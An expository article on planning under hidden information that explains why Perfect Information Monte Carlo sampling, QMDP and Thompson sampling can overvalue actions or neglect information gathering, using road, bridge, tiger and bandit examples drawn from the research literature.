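# Planning as if hidden information were already known: when solving sampled worlds misleads an agent

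## What does it mean to plan as if hidden information were known?

An agent plans under hidden information when it must choose an action without seeing some of the facts that will determine the outcome. A bridge player, for example, cannot see the opponents' cards, and a robot may not know which of two identical corridors it is in. A common method is to guess the hidden facts, solve the problem as though the guess were right and everyone could see it, repeat this for many different guesses, and take the action with the best average result. In games, this method is called Perfect Information Monte Carlo (PIMC). "Perfect information" describes games like chess, where all the pieces are in view, and "Monte Carlo" means random sampling.

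In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) credit PIMC with expert-level programs for bridge and for skat, a German card game for three players. They also report Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's judgment, in their standard AI textbook, that the method can suggest a course of action "no sane person would follow". That judgment rests on a short example.

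### The two roads

Road A leads to a small heap of gold. Road B leads to a fork, where one branch ends at a mound of jewels and a bus runs the traveller over on the other. Smaill (2008), in *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides that follows the textbook, tells this story three times, changing one thing each time. The slides give no numbers, but suppose the gold is worth 10, the jewels 100 and being hit by the bus −1,000.

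In the first version, the traveller knows that the jewels are on the left. Taking road B and turning left is worth 100, while the gold on road A is worth 10, so the traveller should take B. In the second version, the traveller knows that the jewels are on the right, and B is again worth 100. In the third, the traveller doesn't know which branch has the jewels and can't find out along the way. Road B then gives an equal chance of 100 or −1,000, which averages −450, so the traveller should take A.

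A planner that averages over solved worlds never works on the third problem. It solves the first two, gets 100 for road B both times, averages the results, and recommends B by a margin of ten to one. But an action can be best in every possible case without being the best choice for an agent who doesn't know which case is real. B was best in each case only when followed by a particular turn, and the turn was different in the two cases. "B, then left" and "B, then right" are separate plans, and a traveller who reaches the fork without knowing which turn is right has to choose one of them. Researchers call this error strategy fusion. The calculation credits the agent with different choices in situations the agent cannot tell apart.

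The figure of 100 is the *clairvoyant value* of road B, meaning what B would be worth if the traveller learned all the hidden facts immediately after taking it. The mistake is to treat it as the value of B to a traveller who will still be guessing.

The same thing happens in card games. In a small four-card game on Smaill's slides, when the cards are face up, the first player's best line against each of two possible opposing hands is worth 0. When the first player knows only that the opponent holds one of those two hands, the value drops to −0.5.

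### Worlds, information sets and beliefs

A *possible world* is one complete assignment of the hidden facts that fits everything the agent has seen. Suppose that South, near the end of a card game, knows that the only cards still hidden are the queen and jack of spades, and that West has one and East has the other. There are two possible worlds, one in which West has the queen and East the jack, and one in which West has the jack and East the queen. If West now plays the jack, only the second world still fits.

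Before that happens, South faces two situations that look identical to South. Together they make up South's *information set*, the set of all situations an agent cannot tell apart and in which it must therefore act the same way. Each player has their own information sets. West can tell these two situations apart, because West sees one of the two cards and can work out the other. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, write the requirement as π(·|*h*) = π(·|*h*′) for any two histories *h* and *h*′ in the same information set, where π gives the probability of each action. So South may choose a card at random, but the odds must be the same in both worlds. The traveller at the fork is under the same restriction, which the averaging calculation ignores.

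A *belief* is the agent's probabilities over the possible worlds. South might begin at 50% for each world. Suppose West made an earlier bid that West would make three times in four with the queen and one time in four with the jack. By Bayes's rule, South's belief should move to 75% for the world where West has the queen. The information set still has the same two members, since South still cannot see the cards, but the best play may well have changed.

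The standard model of a single agent acting over time without seeing the full state of its surroundings is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought this model into AI planning from operations research in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. In a POMDP, the value of an action depends on the agent's belief. With the values above, road B is better than the gold only when the traveller is at least about 92% sure which branch has the jewels. The clairvoyant value of B, however, is 100 whether the traveller is 50% sure or 99% sure.

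### The method, step by step

Arjonilla and colleagues set out PIMC as a short loop:

1. Sample a possible world, using the agent's belief to decide how likely each one is to come up.
2. Try each available action in that world.
3. After each action, solve the rest of the problem with everything visible, and add the result to that action's score.
4. Go back to the first step with a fresh world, until the time runs out.
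5. Choose the action with the best average score.

Programs sample worlds because there are usually too many to solve. Once play begins in bridge, a player can see two of the four hands, and the other 26 cards can be divided in 10,400,600 ways, according to the course notes *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*. A program that could solve all of them would weight each by its probability instead of sampling.

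A good sample also has to reflect any clues the agent has. Ginsberg (2000), in *Monte Carlo Methods*, describes how his bridge program, GIB, deals hands that fit the bidding and then adjusts their weights as play proceeds. If West would have been wrong to hold back the king, and West did not play it, GIB gives less weight to the deals in which West has the king. This is ordinary, careful reasoning about hidden cards, and it happens before the step that causes the trouble.

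The program treats hidden information as known in the third step, when it solves each sampled world. It may do this with an exhaustive search, a batch of random playouts or a neural network's estimate, but in each case it works on a game in which every player, opponents included, sees every card. Bridge players call this playing *double dummy*, since in ordinary bridge only one hand, the dummy, lies face up on the table.

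Suppose the program draws 100 samples, with the jewels on the left in 53 and on the right in 47. Road A scores 10 in every sample. Road B scores 100 in every sample, because the solver turns left in the first 53 and right in the other 47, so the program sends the traveller down B. Programs of this kind normally plan afresh before each move, so at the fork it runs the loop again with "left" and "right" as the candidate actions. With the same samples, left averages −417 and right −483. These averages are sound because there is nothing left to decide after the turn, but they come too late for the traveller to choose Road A, unless the traveller can walk back.

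### Averaging and voting

There are two ways to combine the solved worlds, and they can give different advice. Write *b*(*w*) for the probability of world *w*, and *V*(*w*, *a*) for the value of taking action *a* in world *w* when everything is visible from then on. The averaging variant, which is the one in the loop above, picks the action with the largest

Σ *b*(*w*) · *V*(*w*, *a*), summed over the worlds.

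The voting variant solves each world once, notes which first action was best there, and picks the action that was best most often. Researchers in online scheduling, where a program must commit to decisions while requests are still arriving, call averaging the "expectation" algorithm and voting "consensus". Voting takes less computation. With ten actions and fifty sampled worlds, averaging may need 500 solutions and voting needs 50, so a program with very little time can use the time saved to solve more samples.

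In the road example so far, both variants choose B. They choose differently if the traveller has to commit to a full route at the start, so that the options are the gold, the left branch and the right branch. Averaging then correctly chooses the gold, which scores 10, while each branch scores −450. Voting wrongly chooses one of the branches, because each branch is best in half the worlds and the gold, which is never best, gets no votes.

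Averaging and voting introduce the false assumption at different points. Averaging evaluates the same first action in every world, as the information set requires, and lets only later choices depend on facts the agent cannot see. Voting picks the best first action separately in each world, then chooses the one picked most often. It also ignores the size of each gain or loss, so an action that is slightly better in sixty worlds wins even if it is disastrous in the other forty. A cautious action that is second best in every world can have the highest average, but it gets no votes.

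### One idea under several names

Researchers in different fields have developed versions of this method, often for different problems. Russell and Norvig call it *averaging over clairvoyance*. In game-playing research it is usually called *determinization*, which Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain as setting a specific value for each unknown feature of the game. In automated planning, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) use *hindsight optimization* in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*. The unknowns there are future chance events, and the planner fixes the outcome of each one in advance, then plans using those outcomes.

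The *QMDP* rule for POMDPs goes back to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) states it as choosing the action *a* that maximises Σ *b*(*s*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* runs over the possible states and *Q* is the value of the action in the fully visible version of the problem. This is the averaging formula with states in place of worlds and a complete sum in place of a sample. Spaan notes that the rule assumes all uncertainty about the state disappears after one action.

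In stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with uncertain data, a *wait-and-see* solution is one in which the decision-maker learns the whole scenario before deciding anything. The average value of these solutions is a limit on what any real plan could achieve. A usable plan must also satisfy a *non-anticipativity* constraint, which is the information-set rule in different notation and lets each decision depend only on what is known when it is made.

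### Levy's proposal, and the attraction of a visible problem

In games, the idea seems to have begun with bridge. Ginsberg traces it to David Levy's "The Million Pound Bridge Program", a chapter in a 1989 book on heuristic programming. Levy suggested dealing the unseen cards at random, in keeping with the bidding and play so far, analysing each deal double dummy, and averaging the results. In *GIB*, a longer account of his own program, Ginsberg (2001) adds that Levy does not appear to have realised the approach has problems in practice.

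The main reason to use it anyway is that it takes much less computation. With Ginsberg's search techniques, a program could solve a full 52-card deal, face up, by examining about 18,000 positions on average, which took roughly a second on a 1990s desktop computer. Solving the same game with the cards hidden is much harder. Long and colleagues put the largest poker games solved by 2008 at about 10¹² states. In bridge, a single player's hand can take about 6.35 × 10¹¹ forms, which is already close to that limit without counting the other three hands or the play. Skat uses only 32 cards, but they estimate that it has at least 1.54 × 10¹⁴ information sets for a single starting position.

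In general, the gap arises because hidden facts make a position's value depend on the agent's belief. When everything is visible, a position has one value, which depends only on what can happen from there on, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. When facts are hidden, beliefs vary continuously, and a plan must specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. The simplest exact method Spaan describes for POMDPs stores the value of its plans as a set of vectors. Each further step of lookahead turns *n* vectors into |*A*| · *n*^|*O*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions and |*O*| the number of possible observations. With two actions and two observations, the number of vectors grows from 2 to 8, 128, 32,768, and then more than two billion. Better methods discard most of these vectors as useless, but the discarding itself takes a lot of computation.

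Complexity theory also shows that planning is easier when nothing is hidden. Solving the fully visible problem is P-complete, so the time needed grows manageably, as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The partially observable version is PSPACE-complete, a class for which nobody has a polynomial method and few researchers expect one. A planner that samples worlds and solves each one as if everything were visible only has to solve the easier problem, and it can use any fast solver that already exists for the visible game.

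## Why are these plans overconfident, and why do more samples not help?

Planning as if the hidden information were visible takes less computation, but it solves a different problem. A short proof shows that, for an agent acting alone, the resulting value estimate can be too high but never too low.

Suppose an agent must make a single choice *c* without knowing which world is real. Write *u*(*w*, *c*) for the payoff of that choice in world *w*, and *b*(*w*), as before, for the probability of the world. If the agent could see the world first, it would make the best choice in each one, and its expected payoff would be

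Σ *b*(*w*) · [max over *c* of *u*(*w*, *c*)].

If it can't see the world, it has to make the same choice in all of them, and the most it can expect is

max over *c* of [Σ *b*(*w*) · *u*(*w*, *c*)].

The clairvoyant figure is always at least as large as the expected payoff of the best single choice. In each world, the best choice for that world has a payoff at least as large as that of any given single choice, because that single choice is one of the options. When we weight the payoffs by each world's probability and add them up, the clairvoyant total is therefore at least as large as the total for any single choice, including the best one. The two figures are equal only when one choice is best in every world with nonzero probability.

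At the fork on road B, the expected value is 100 if the traveller knows where the jewels are, but the best single turn without that knowledge is worth −450. The difference of 550 is called the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most the traveller should pay a guide who knows where the jewels are. PIMC overestimates the value of road B by 550 because it assumes the traveller will have this information for free.

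Most agents learn something along the way, which reduces the overestimate. Suppose a signpost at the fork points to the jewels nine times in ten. Following it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so PIMC's figure of 100 is too high by 110 instead of 550. If the signpost is never wrong, PIMC's figure is correct.

The same reasoning covers plans with many steps. The real agent can use only plans in which each step depends on what it has seen by then. A clairvoyant agent can use all of those plans, plus others that depend on facts the real agent will never observe, so its best plan is at least as good. PIMC's score for an action is therefore the action's true value plus whatever the agent would gain from being told the remaining hidden facts. Because the score already includes that gain, finding a clue can't raise it. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing*, a paper on programs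 that play games from a description of the rules, criticises sampling methods for valuing information at zero.

### Opponents who see too much

In a game, the solver also treats the opponents as if they could see everything, which lowers its estimate. Arjonilla and colleagues give a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player either throws in secret or leaves with a score of −0.6. The first player should stay, because throwing at random scores 0 on average. But the solver assumes that the second player sees the throw and beats it, so every throw appears to score −1 and the planner chooses to leave.

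*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes a hand where PIMC may throw away the king of spades for the same reason. PIMC solves each sampled deal as if every player could see all the cards, so the opponent with the ace always captures the king, and the king looks useless. In the real game, that opponent can't see the king and may well hold the ace back.

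A PIMC score in a game therefore contains two opposing errors. Assuming the agent will have knowledge it won't have raises the score, and assuming the same of its opponents lowers it, so the score may be higher or lower than the true value.

### What more samples can fix

As the number of samples grows, the average that PIMC computes converges on the clairvoyant value, so more samples give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the road example, B scores 100 in every sample, so the estimate and its error are the same whether the planner samples one world or a million.

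More samples do help with rare worlds. Consider a version of the story in which 5% of worlds have a bus on both branches, and in the rest the jewels are equally likely to be on either side. The clairvoyant value of B is now 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. A planner that draws only 20 worlds has a 36% chance of missing the double-bus worlds and valuing B at 100. With 10,000 worlds, its estimate will usually fall within a few points of 45. But the traveller can actually expect at best −477.5 on road B, and the larger sample doesn't bring the estimate near that. Since 45 is more than 10, the planner still turns down the gold.

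Cazenave and Ventos describe a bridge hand with a rare danger that a small sample can miss. The declarer, the player trying to win the promised number of tricks, can lose a spade trick only if one opponent holds the jack and all the other missing spades. A strong human player tests for this by playing the king first. If a program's sample contains no such deal, its calculations will show no benefit from this play, but a larger sample would reveal the benefit.

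The claim that sampling can't cure the remaining errors goes back to a long 1998 critique of the method by Ian Frank and David Basin, which used bridge as its case study. Long and colleagues summarise the method as prone to two distinct errors "irrespective of the number of hypothetical worlds examined", which Frank and Basin named strategy fusion and non-locality. Ginsberg's experience is at least consistent with this. He reports in *GIB* that once his program used 500 deals per decision, tests showed little or no improvement from extra time.

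### Four ways to play a hand

Ginsberg's paper also has a clear example of the overestimate. The declarer is missing the queen of spades, which West and East are equally likely to hold, and has four lines of play. Line A makes the contract if West has the queen, and line B makes it if East does. Line C puts off the guess. Line D, which Ginsberg calls the clever line, works wherever the queen is.

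In this example, a made contract scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, and the declarer sees nothing before the postponed guess that would help in making it.

| Line | Queen with West | Queen with East | PIMC's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: play East for the queen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: guess later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D: the clever line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

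The entries for line C in the two middle columns come from solving each deal face up. Each time, the solver postpones the guess and then plays for the queen to be where it actually is. A real declarer can't see the queen and has to choose between West and East, so C is worth no more than guessing at once. PIMC scores C and D equally and picks between them at random, so it makes the contract 75% of the time, although the declarer could make it every time by choosing D.

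Breaking the tie in favour of D would fix this example, but a small change brings the error back. Suppose some unrelated accident defeats D in one deal out of twenty. D's score drops to 0.95, and PIMC now always chooses C, giving up a 95% chance for a 50% one. Learning more about the queen doesn't reliably help either. If the bidding makes West 75% likely to have it, the real value of C rises to 0.75, but PIMC still scores it at 1.

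Line C occurs in real bridge hands. In an example that Cazenave and Ventos take from Ginsberg, the declarer's side has the king, jack, ten and seven of spades in one hand and the ace, nine, eight and six in the other. The declarer can trap the missing queen by leading through the opponent who has it, a play called a finesse, but has to guess which opponent that is. PIMC counts all four spade tricks as certain, while Cazenave and Ventos put the real chance of taking them at 50%.

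### When strategy fusion changes the move

Arjonilla and colleagues formally define strategy fusion, which the first section introduced at the fork in the road. A policy *creates strategy fusion* at an information set if it assigns different actions to two histories in that set. They measure the amount of strategy fusion by counting the information sets where this happens. In the road example, the count is one, for the fork. The count is useful in proofs, but it doesn't reflect the stakes, so it would still be one if the wrong turn cost the traveller only a penny.

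Strategy fusion does not always lead to a bad move. Long and colleagues show this with a small tree in which a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1. If the player goes left, they must then choose between two moves, one of which wins only in world 1 and the other only in world 2. If the player goes right, the payoff is 1 in both worlds. When the worlds are equally likely, going left is worth 0, but PIMC scores it at 1, the same as going right, and may choose it. If the payoff on the right were −1 instead, PIMC would still overestimate the left at 1, but left would be the correct move.

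From this they conclude that strategy fusion causes an actual mistake only if two conditions hold. First, one part of the tree must contain moves whose values change in opposite directions across the worlds, so that the player would need to know the world to choose well. Second, a move elsewhere in the tree must be guaranteed to be better.

PIMC can make this mistake even when the better action doesn't guarantee a win. Suppose that going right wins in 80% of cases, whatever the player does afterwards, and loses in the rest. It is then worth 0.6 on average, but PIMC will still choose a left turn worth 0. The mistake comes from differences in how much PIMC overestimates each action. Call this overestimate the action's gap. PIMC prefers a worse action to a better one whenever the worse action's gap exceeds the better one's by more than the difference between their true values. In the two-road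 example, B has a gap of 550 and A has none, while A is better by 460, so PIMC ranks them in the wrong order. If both roads led to the same kind of fork, both scores would be 550 too high and PIMC would rank them correctly.

This partly explains how a method with such an obvious flaw can play well. Large errors in the scores do not harm the choice of move when they are about the same for every move.

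### When a position's value depends on the rest of the game

Frank and Basin's other error, non-locality, concerns what the agent should infer from how the game reached its current position. Unlike a chess program, a program facing hidden information cannot ignore that history. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019), a paper on a cooperative card game, explains that the likely values of the hidden facts depend on the earlier moves.

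Long and colleagues illustrate it with a two-player game tree. An informed player knows which of two equally likely worlds is real, and may either stop the game or pass. Stopping wins for the informed player in world 1 and loses in world 2. After a pass, the other player must guess which world is real, and wins if the guess is correct.

The guesser should always say "world 2". In world 1 the informed player could have won immediately, so getting a turn tells the guesser that this is world 2. A planner that samples both worlds equally often from this position gives the two guesses the same score and picks one at random.

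The guesser's evidence about which world is real comes from the payoff for stopping, a branch the game never entered. If stopping lost in world 1 as well, the informed player would have no reason to act differently in the two worlds, so a pass would reveal nothing. The guesser's position would then be worth less, even though every payoff after the pass would be the same.

Inferring world 2 from a pass is safe against a strong opponent, though it may miss a chance to exploit a weak one who passes in world 1 as a bluff. Suppose world 1 has a 75% chance of being real. Guessing "world 2" wins 25% of the time against any opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more, because the informed player can always take the win in world 1 by stopping. Guessing "world 1" wins 75% of the time against an informed player who always passes, but it never wins against one who stops in world 1 and passes in world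 2.

Bridge players make such inferences all the time. Cazenave and Ventos give a hand from the Canadian player Fred Gitelman in which the declarer has promised to take twelve of the thirteen tricks. West wins the first trick with the ace of diamonds and then leads a small club. If West had the queen of clubs, he would be very unlikely to lead that suit and risk giving away the trick that would defeat the contract, so the declarer can conclude that East has the queen. GIB does not make this inference and plays as if West had the queen.

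### A good choice that ruins the plan

Non-locality can also cause errors in a search that obeys the information-set rule. In the published version of their paper, Cazenave and Ventos illustrate this with three equally likely worlds. They write the result of a line of play as a vector, so [1 0 0] means a win in world 1 and a loss in worlds 2 and 3.

The agent first goes left or right. Going right loses in every world. If it goes left, the opponent, who can see which world is real, moves the game to position X or Y. At X the agent has two moves, with results [1 0 0] and [0 1 1]. At Y the best available result is [1 0 0].

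At X, the move with result [0 1 1] wins in two of the three worlds, and the other move wins in only one. A search that considers X alone and picks a single move there for all three worlds, thus avoiding strategy fusion at X, will pick [0 1 1]. But in world 1 the opponent sends the game to X, where that move loses, and in worlds 2 and 3 the opponent sends it to Y, where the agent loses anyway. The left branch's result is therefore [0 0 0], which gives the search no reason to prefer it to the right branch.

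If the agent plans to play [1 0 0] at X, it wins in world 1 wherever the opponent sends it. It loses in worlds 2 and 3 whatever it plans at X, because the opponent can send it to Y. So going left is worth a third of a win only if the agent plans the move that looks half as good at X. A search can find this move by keeping both moves at X until it has compared them with the outcomes at Y.

Ordinary PIMC behaves differently in this tree and makes the correct first move. It solves each world separately and finds that the left branch wins in world 1 and loses in the other two, so it goes left. If the game then reaches X and PIMC samples the three worlds equally, it plays [0 1 1]. Against an opponent who expects this, the game reaches X only in world 1, where that move loses.

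Better inference alone would not correct PIMC's belief at X, because the right belief depends on what the agent is going to do there. Inference from past moves does deal with much of the non-locality in practice. But if the agent means to play [0 1 1], an opponent who knows this will send it to X only in world 1. If the agent means to play [1 0 0], the opponent gains nothing by avoiding X in worlds 2 and 3, so all three worlds may be possible again. A program that works out its belief before choosing a move can't capture this, because the belief and the move depend on each other.

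There is some direct evidence that these faults matter in bridge. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, tested Monte Carlo sampling on a large set of bridge problems from an expert text, and it solved 66% of them. The better of their two new algorithms solved over 95%, and its answers exposed five errors in the text. Problems in a bridge book are chosen to teach something, so sampling probably fails less often on ordinary deals.

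### Wrong values, wrong actions and wrong beliefs

A planner can also go wrong because it has the wrong probabilities for the worlds. *Lecture 10* (Sturtevant, 2011), a set of slides from a course on game-playing programs, lists this as a drawback separate from Frank and Basin's errors, and the road example shows why the distinction is useful.

Suppose a stranger persuades the traveller that the jewels are on the left with 95% probability, when the evidence supports only 50%. The traveller correctly calculates that "B, then left" would be worth 45 on that belief, and takes a route that is actually worth −450. This is not strategy fusion, because the plan specifies a single turn; the traveller needed better evidence about the stranger.

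A traveller who knows that the chances are even and averages over solved worlds takes the same road for a different reason. This traveller's probabilities are already correct, but the value they assign to road B is wrong.

If road A held something worth −600 instead of the gold, the averaging traveller would still expect 100 from road B, whose true value is −450, but B would now be the right choice. This overestimate does no harm if the traveller uses it only to choose between the two roads, but it can if the traveller also uses it to decide whether to leave home. Bridge programs face a similar decision in the bidding, where they must commit to a number of tricks before play begins. Cazenave and Ventos point out that a program that counts four certain tricks in the spade suit described earlier may bid a contract that it will make only half the time.

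## When does such a planner undervalue finding things out?

Solving worlds as if everything were visible overestimates some actions more than others, and it is especially likely to undervalue actions that provide information relative to the others. A medical test is useful only because its result may change the doctor's choice of treatment. A planner that assumes the doctor will learn the answer anyway assigns no value to the information from the test.

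### Acting on a belief

The POMDP makes this precise. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build the model from a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability that the agent then observes *o*. After each step, Bayes's rule turns the agent's belief *b* into a new one:

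*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) · [Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *b*(*s*)] / P(*o* | *b*, *a*), summing over the states *s*.

In one example, a robot is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, it assigns a probability of 10% to being in the first square and 45% each to the second and fourth. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability for the fourth square rises to 74%.

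The belief summarises the whole history of actions and observations, as *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains. The exact value of an action is

*Q*(*b*, *a*) = *R*(*b*, *a*) + γ · Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) · [max over *a*′ of *Q*(*b*′, *a*′)], where the sum is over the observations *o*.

Here *R*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, *b*′ is the belief after observing *o*, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The value of information enters through *b*′, because a good test leads to beliefs from which the agent can choose better. The model doesn't put such tests in a separate category. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that almost any action both changes the world and provides information, since stopping to ask the way delays a robot, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

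The QMDP rule of Littman and colleagues replaces this calculation with an easier one. It first solves the fully visible problem,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ · Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · [max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)], summing over the next states *s*′,

and then picks the action with the highest average under the belief. The observation function *O* has disappeared. If an engineer swapped a perfect sensor for a broken one, the agent's later beliefs would change, but at any given belief every action would keep the same score.

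*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) therefore describes the rule as ignoring the value of future information gathering. A QMDP agent can still gather information, and it does so even in the best-known example.

### The tiger behind the door

An agent faces two closed doors, with a treasure worth 10 behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. It can open a door or listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. These numbers come from Kaelbling and colleagues, in whose version the tiger is placed behind a random door after each opening and the game continues. Here, the problem ends when a door opens, and there is no discounting.

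At even odds, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If the agent knew where the tiger was, it would take the treasure, so QMDP scores listening at −1 + 10 = 9, and the agent listens.

The QMDP agent keeps listening until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. If it believes with probability *p* that a door is safe, opening that door is worth 110*p* − 100, which exceeds 9 only when *p* is above 99.1%. A lead of two makes the agent 97.0% sure, and a lead of three makes it 99.5% sure. Reaching a lead of three takes about 4.2 listens on average, and the whole plan is worth about 5.2, which is the best any agent can do. Stopping at a lead of two is worth 4.0, and waiting for a lead of four is worth 4.2. QMDP therefore acts optimally in this problem, although it overestimates the problem's value by nearly 4.

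QMDP's perfect play is partly luck, because its score for listening doesn't depend on how accurate listening is. If listening is right only 65% of the time, QMDP still scores it at 9, so the agent still listens until it is 99.1% sure, which now takes a lead of eight and about 26 listens. That plan is worth −17, while opening at a lead of four would be worth −9.8. *Convex Is Back* (2025) gives formulas for the extreme cases in the version where the game continues. With a discount factor of 0.95, the game is worth −20 to the agent if listening is useless and about 87 if listening is always right. QMDP scores listening at 189 in both cases.

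Now give the agent one more option, which is to wait. Waiting costs 0.5 and reveals nothing.

| First action | QMDP's score | True value, with the best play afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | −45 | −45 |
| Listen | 9 | 5.2 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 4.7 |

QMDP scores waiting at −0.5 + 10 = 9.5, so the agent waits. It learns nothing, so its belief stays at even odds and the next comparison comes out the same. The agent will never listen or open a door, and it will lose 0.5 at every step for as long as the problem runs. The postponed guess in Ginsberg's bridge example gets its full score for the same reason, but a bridge player eventually runs out of cards and has to guess.

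Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) use a similar problem in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*. The agent is in one of two equally likely states and wins 1 for guessing which. It may also wait, which gives it no information and has a 20% chance of switching the state. Guessing at once is worth 0.5, and no plan does better. QMDP scores waiting at γ, which is at least 0.9 here. The fast informed bound, a more careful method, assumes that the agent learns each state one step late and scores waiting at 0.8γ. Assuming a two-step delay still gives waiting a score of 0.68γ², which is at least 0.55. An agent that acted on any of these scores would keep waiting. Krale and colleagues instead use the scores as upper limits to help an exact solver discard bad plans, a purpose for which overestimates are safe.

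So the averaging variant gives the same credit for delay whether or not the agent observes anything in the meantime. The agent listened in the original tiger problem because listening carried the smallest penalty of any way to put off choosing a door. Littman and colleagues had noted that in some problems a QMDP agent never investigates. A footnote in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) corrects the common view by adding that in other problems the agent does investigate, even though a fully informed agent would have no reason to.

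### Tests that are never best in any world

Voting fails differently. In each world, the best first action is to open the door that doesn't hide the tiger. Listening first would reduce the gain from 10 to 9, so it gets no votes, and neither does waiting. A voting planner therefore opens a door immediately and gets −45 on average. It would do the same if listening were always accurate and lowered the reward only slightly. The same problem affects any test that only lowers the reward in every world, including asking a person what they want.

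*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) defines an *informative action* as one that produces an observation but that the best plan would never include if the hidden state were visible. The paper argues that if the information is worth more than the action's cost, QMDP and hindsight optimization, which solves sampled futures, will fall short of the optimum by at least the difference. A designer can look for informative actions without solving the POMDP.

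Their argument is right about voting but too strong for averaging. In their version of the tiger problem, opening the safe door earns a reward of 100, opening the tiger's door earns 0, and listening subtracts 1 and always reveals where the tiger is. They say that both methods will open a door without listening and get 50 on average, although listening first would get 99. But under the averaging formula they print, listening scores −1 + 100 = 99 and each door scores 50, so a planner that follows the formula will listen.

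Averaging does worse in their second example. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and looks for a car in one of the other cells. Entering the car's cell earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1. The drone can also climb and look over the whole grid, which loses 2. The trip ends when the drone returns to the centre or has lost more than 5 points. Looking first and then flying straight to the car scores 96 on average. Arora and colleagues calculate that a drone using hindsight optimization at every step scores only 34.1.

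The drone skips the look by a margin of half a point, although looking is actually better by about 62 points. The planner assumes that it will know the car's position after the first step, so it scores a move in any direction at 96.5, because even a wrong first move means only a short detour. It scores looking at 96. If looking carried a penalty of 1, like an ordinary move, it would score 97 and the drone would look.

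### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, a popular method for learning by trial and error, has the same weakness as voting. It draws one possible world from the agent's belief and takes the action that would be best in that world, which amounts to voting with a single sample. Researchers devised it for the multi-armed bandit, a problem where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. It works well there because the only way to learn about an option is to try it, and the options most worth learning about are those that might be best.

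Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give several examples where trying one option can reveal something about the others. In the simplest, one of *K* numbered options always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra option gives 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of the winning option, so trying it once identifies the winner. Its reward is never more than 1/2, so it isn't the best choice in any world and Thompson sampling never tries it. With 100 numbered options, the agent makes 49.5 tries that earn no reward, on average, before it finds the winner. If it tried the extra option once instead, it would give up less than 1 in reward.

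An averaging planner would try the extra option, but only because its immediate payoff is higher on average (0.026, against 0.01 for each of the others). The planner assumes that it will know the winner after one step whatever it does, so it gives the extra option no credit for revealing the winner. If the extra option's payoffs were a hundredth as large, they would still identify the winner, but the planner would no longer choose that option.

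Such a planner can pass up information even when gathering it would not reduce its expected reward. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of *d* components is live, and the agent may test any group of them. A group of size *k* gives a reward of 1/*k* if it contains the live component and nothing otherwise. Larger groups are more likely to contain the live component but give smaller rewards, so every group of components that might still be live has the same expected reward. The agent could therefore test half of these components at a time without losing expected reward, and with 1,024 components it would find the live one in ten tests. An agent that knew which component was live would test it alone, so Thompson sampling tests components one at a time and may need about a thousand tests.

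The third example is closer to a commercial problem. A shop offers *m* products at a time to a customer who is one of *n* types. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill the display with products for that type, so Thompson sampling always offers products for a single type. When customers' preferences are strong, a display that mixes products for different types identifies the customer's type about *m* times faster.

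Russo and Van Roy's alternative, *information-directed sampling*, puts a price on information. At each step it chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise

(expected loss this step)² / (information gained about which action is best).

The loss is how far an action's payoff falls short of the best action's, and the information gain is the expected drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Information-directed sampling tries the extra option in the first example and tests half the components in the second.

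Information is worth seeking only if it helps show which action is best. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display as many products as it likes, and so should display everything. A method that seeks any information about the customer will instead keep removing products to find out which one the customer likes fifth or sixth best, although the answer couldn't change what the shop should do.

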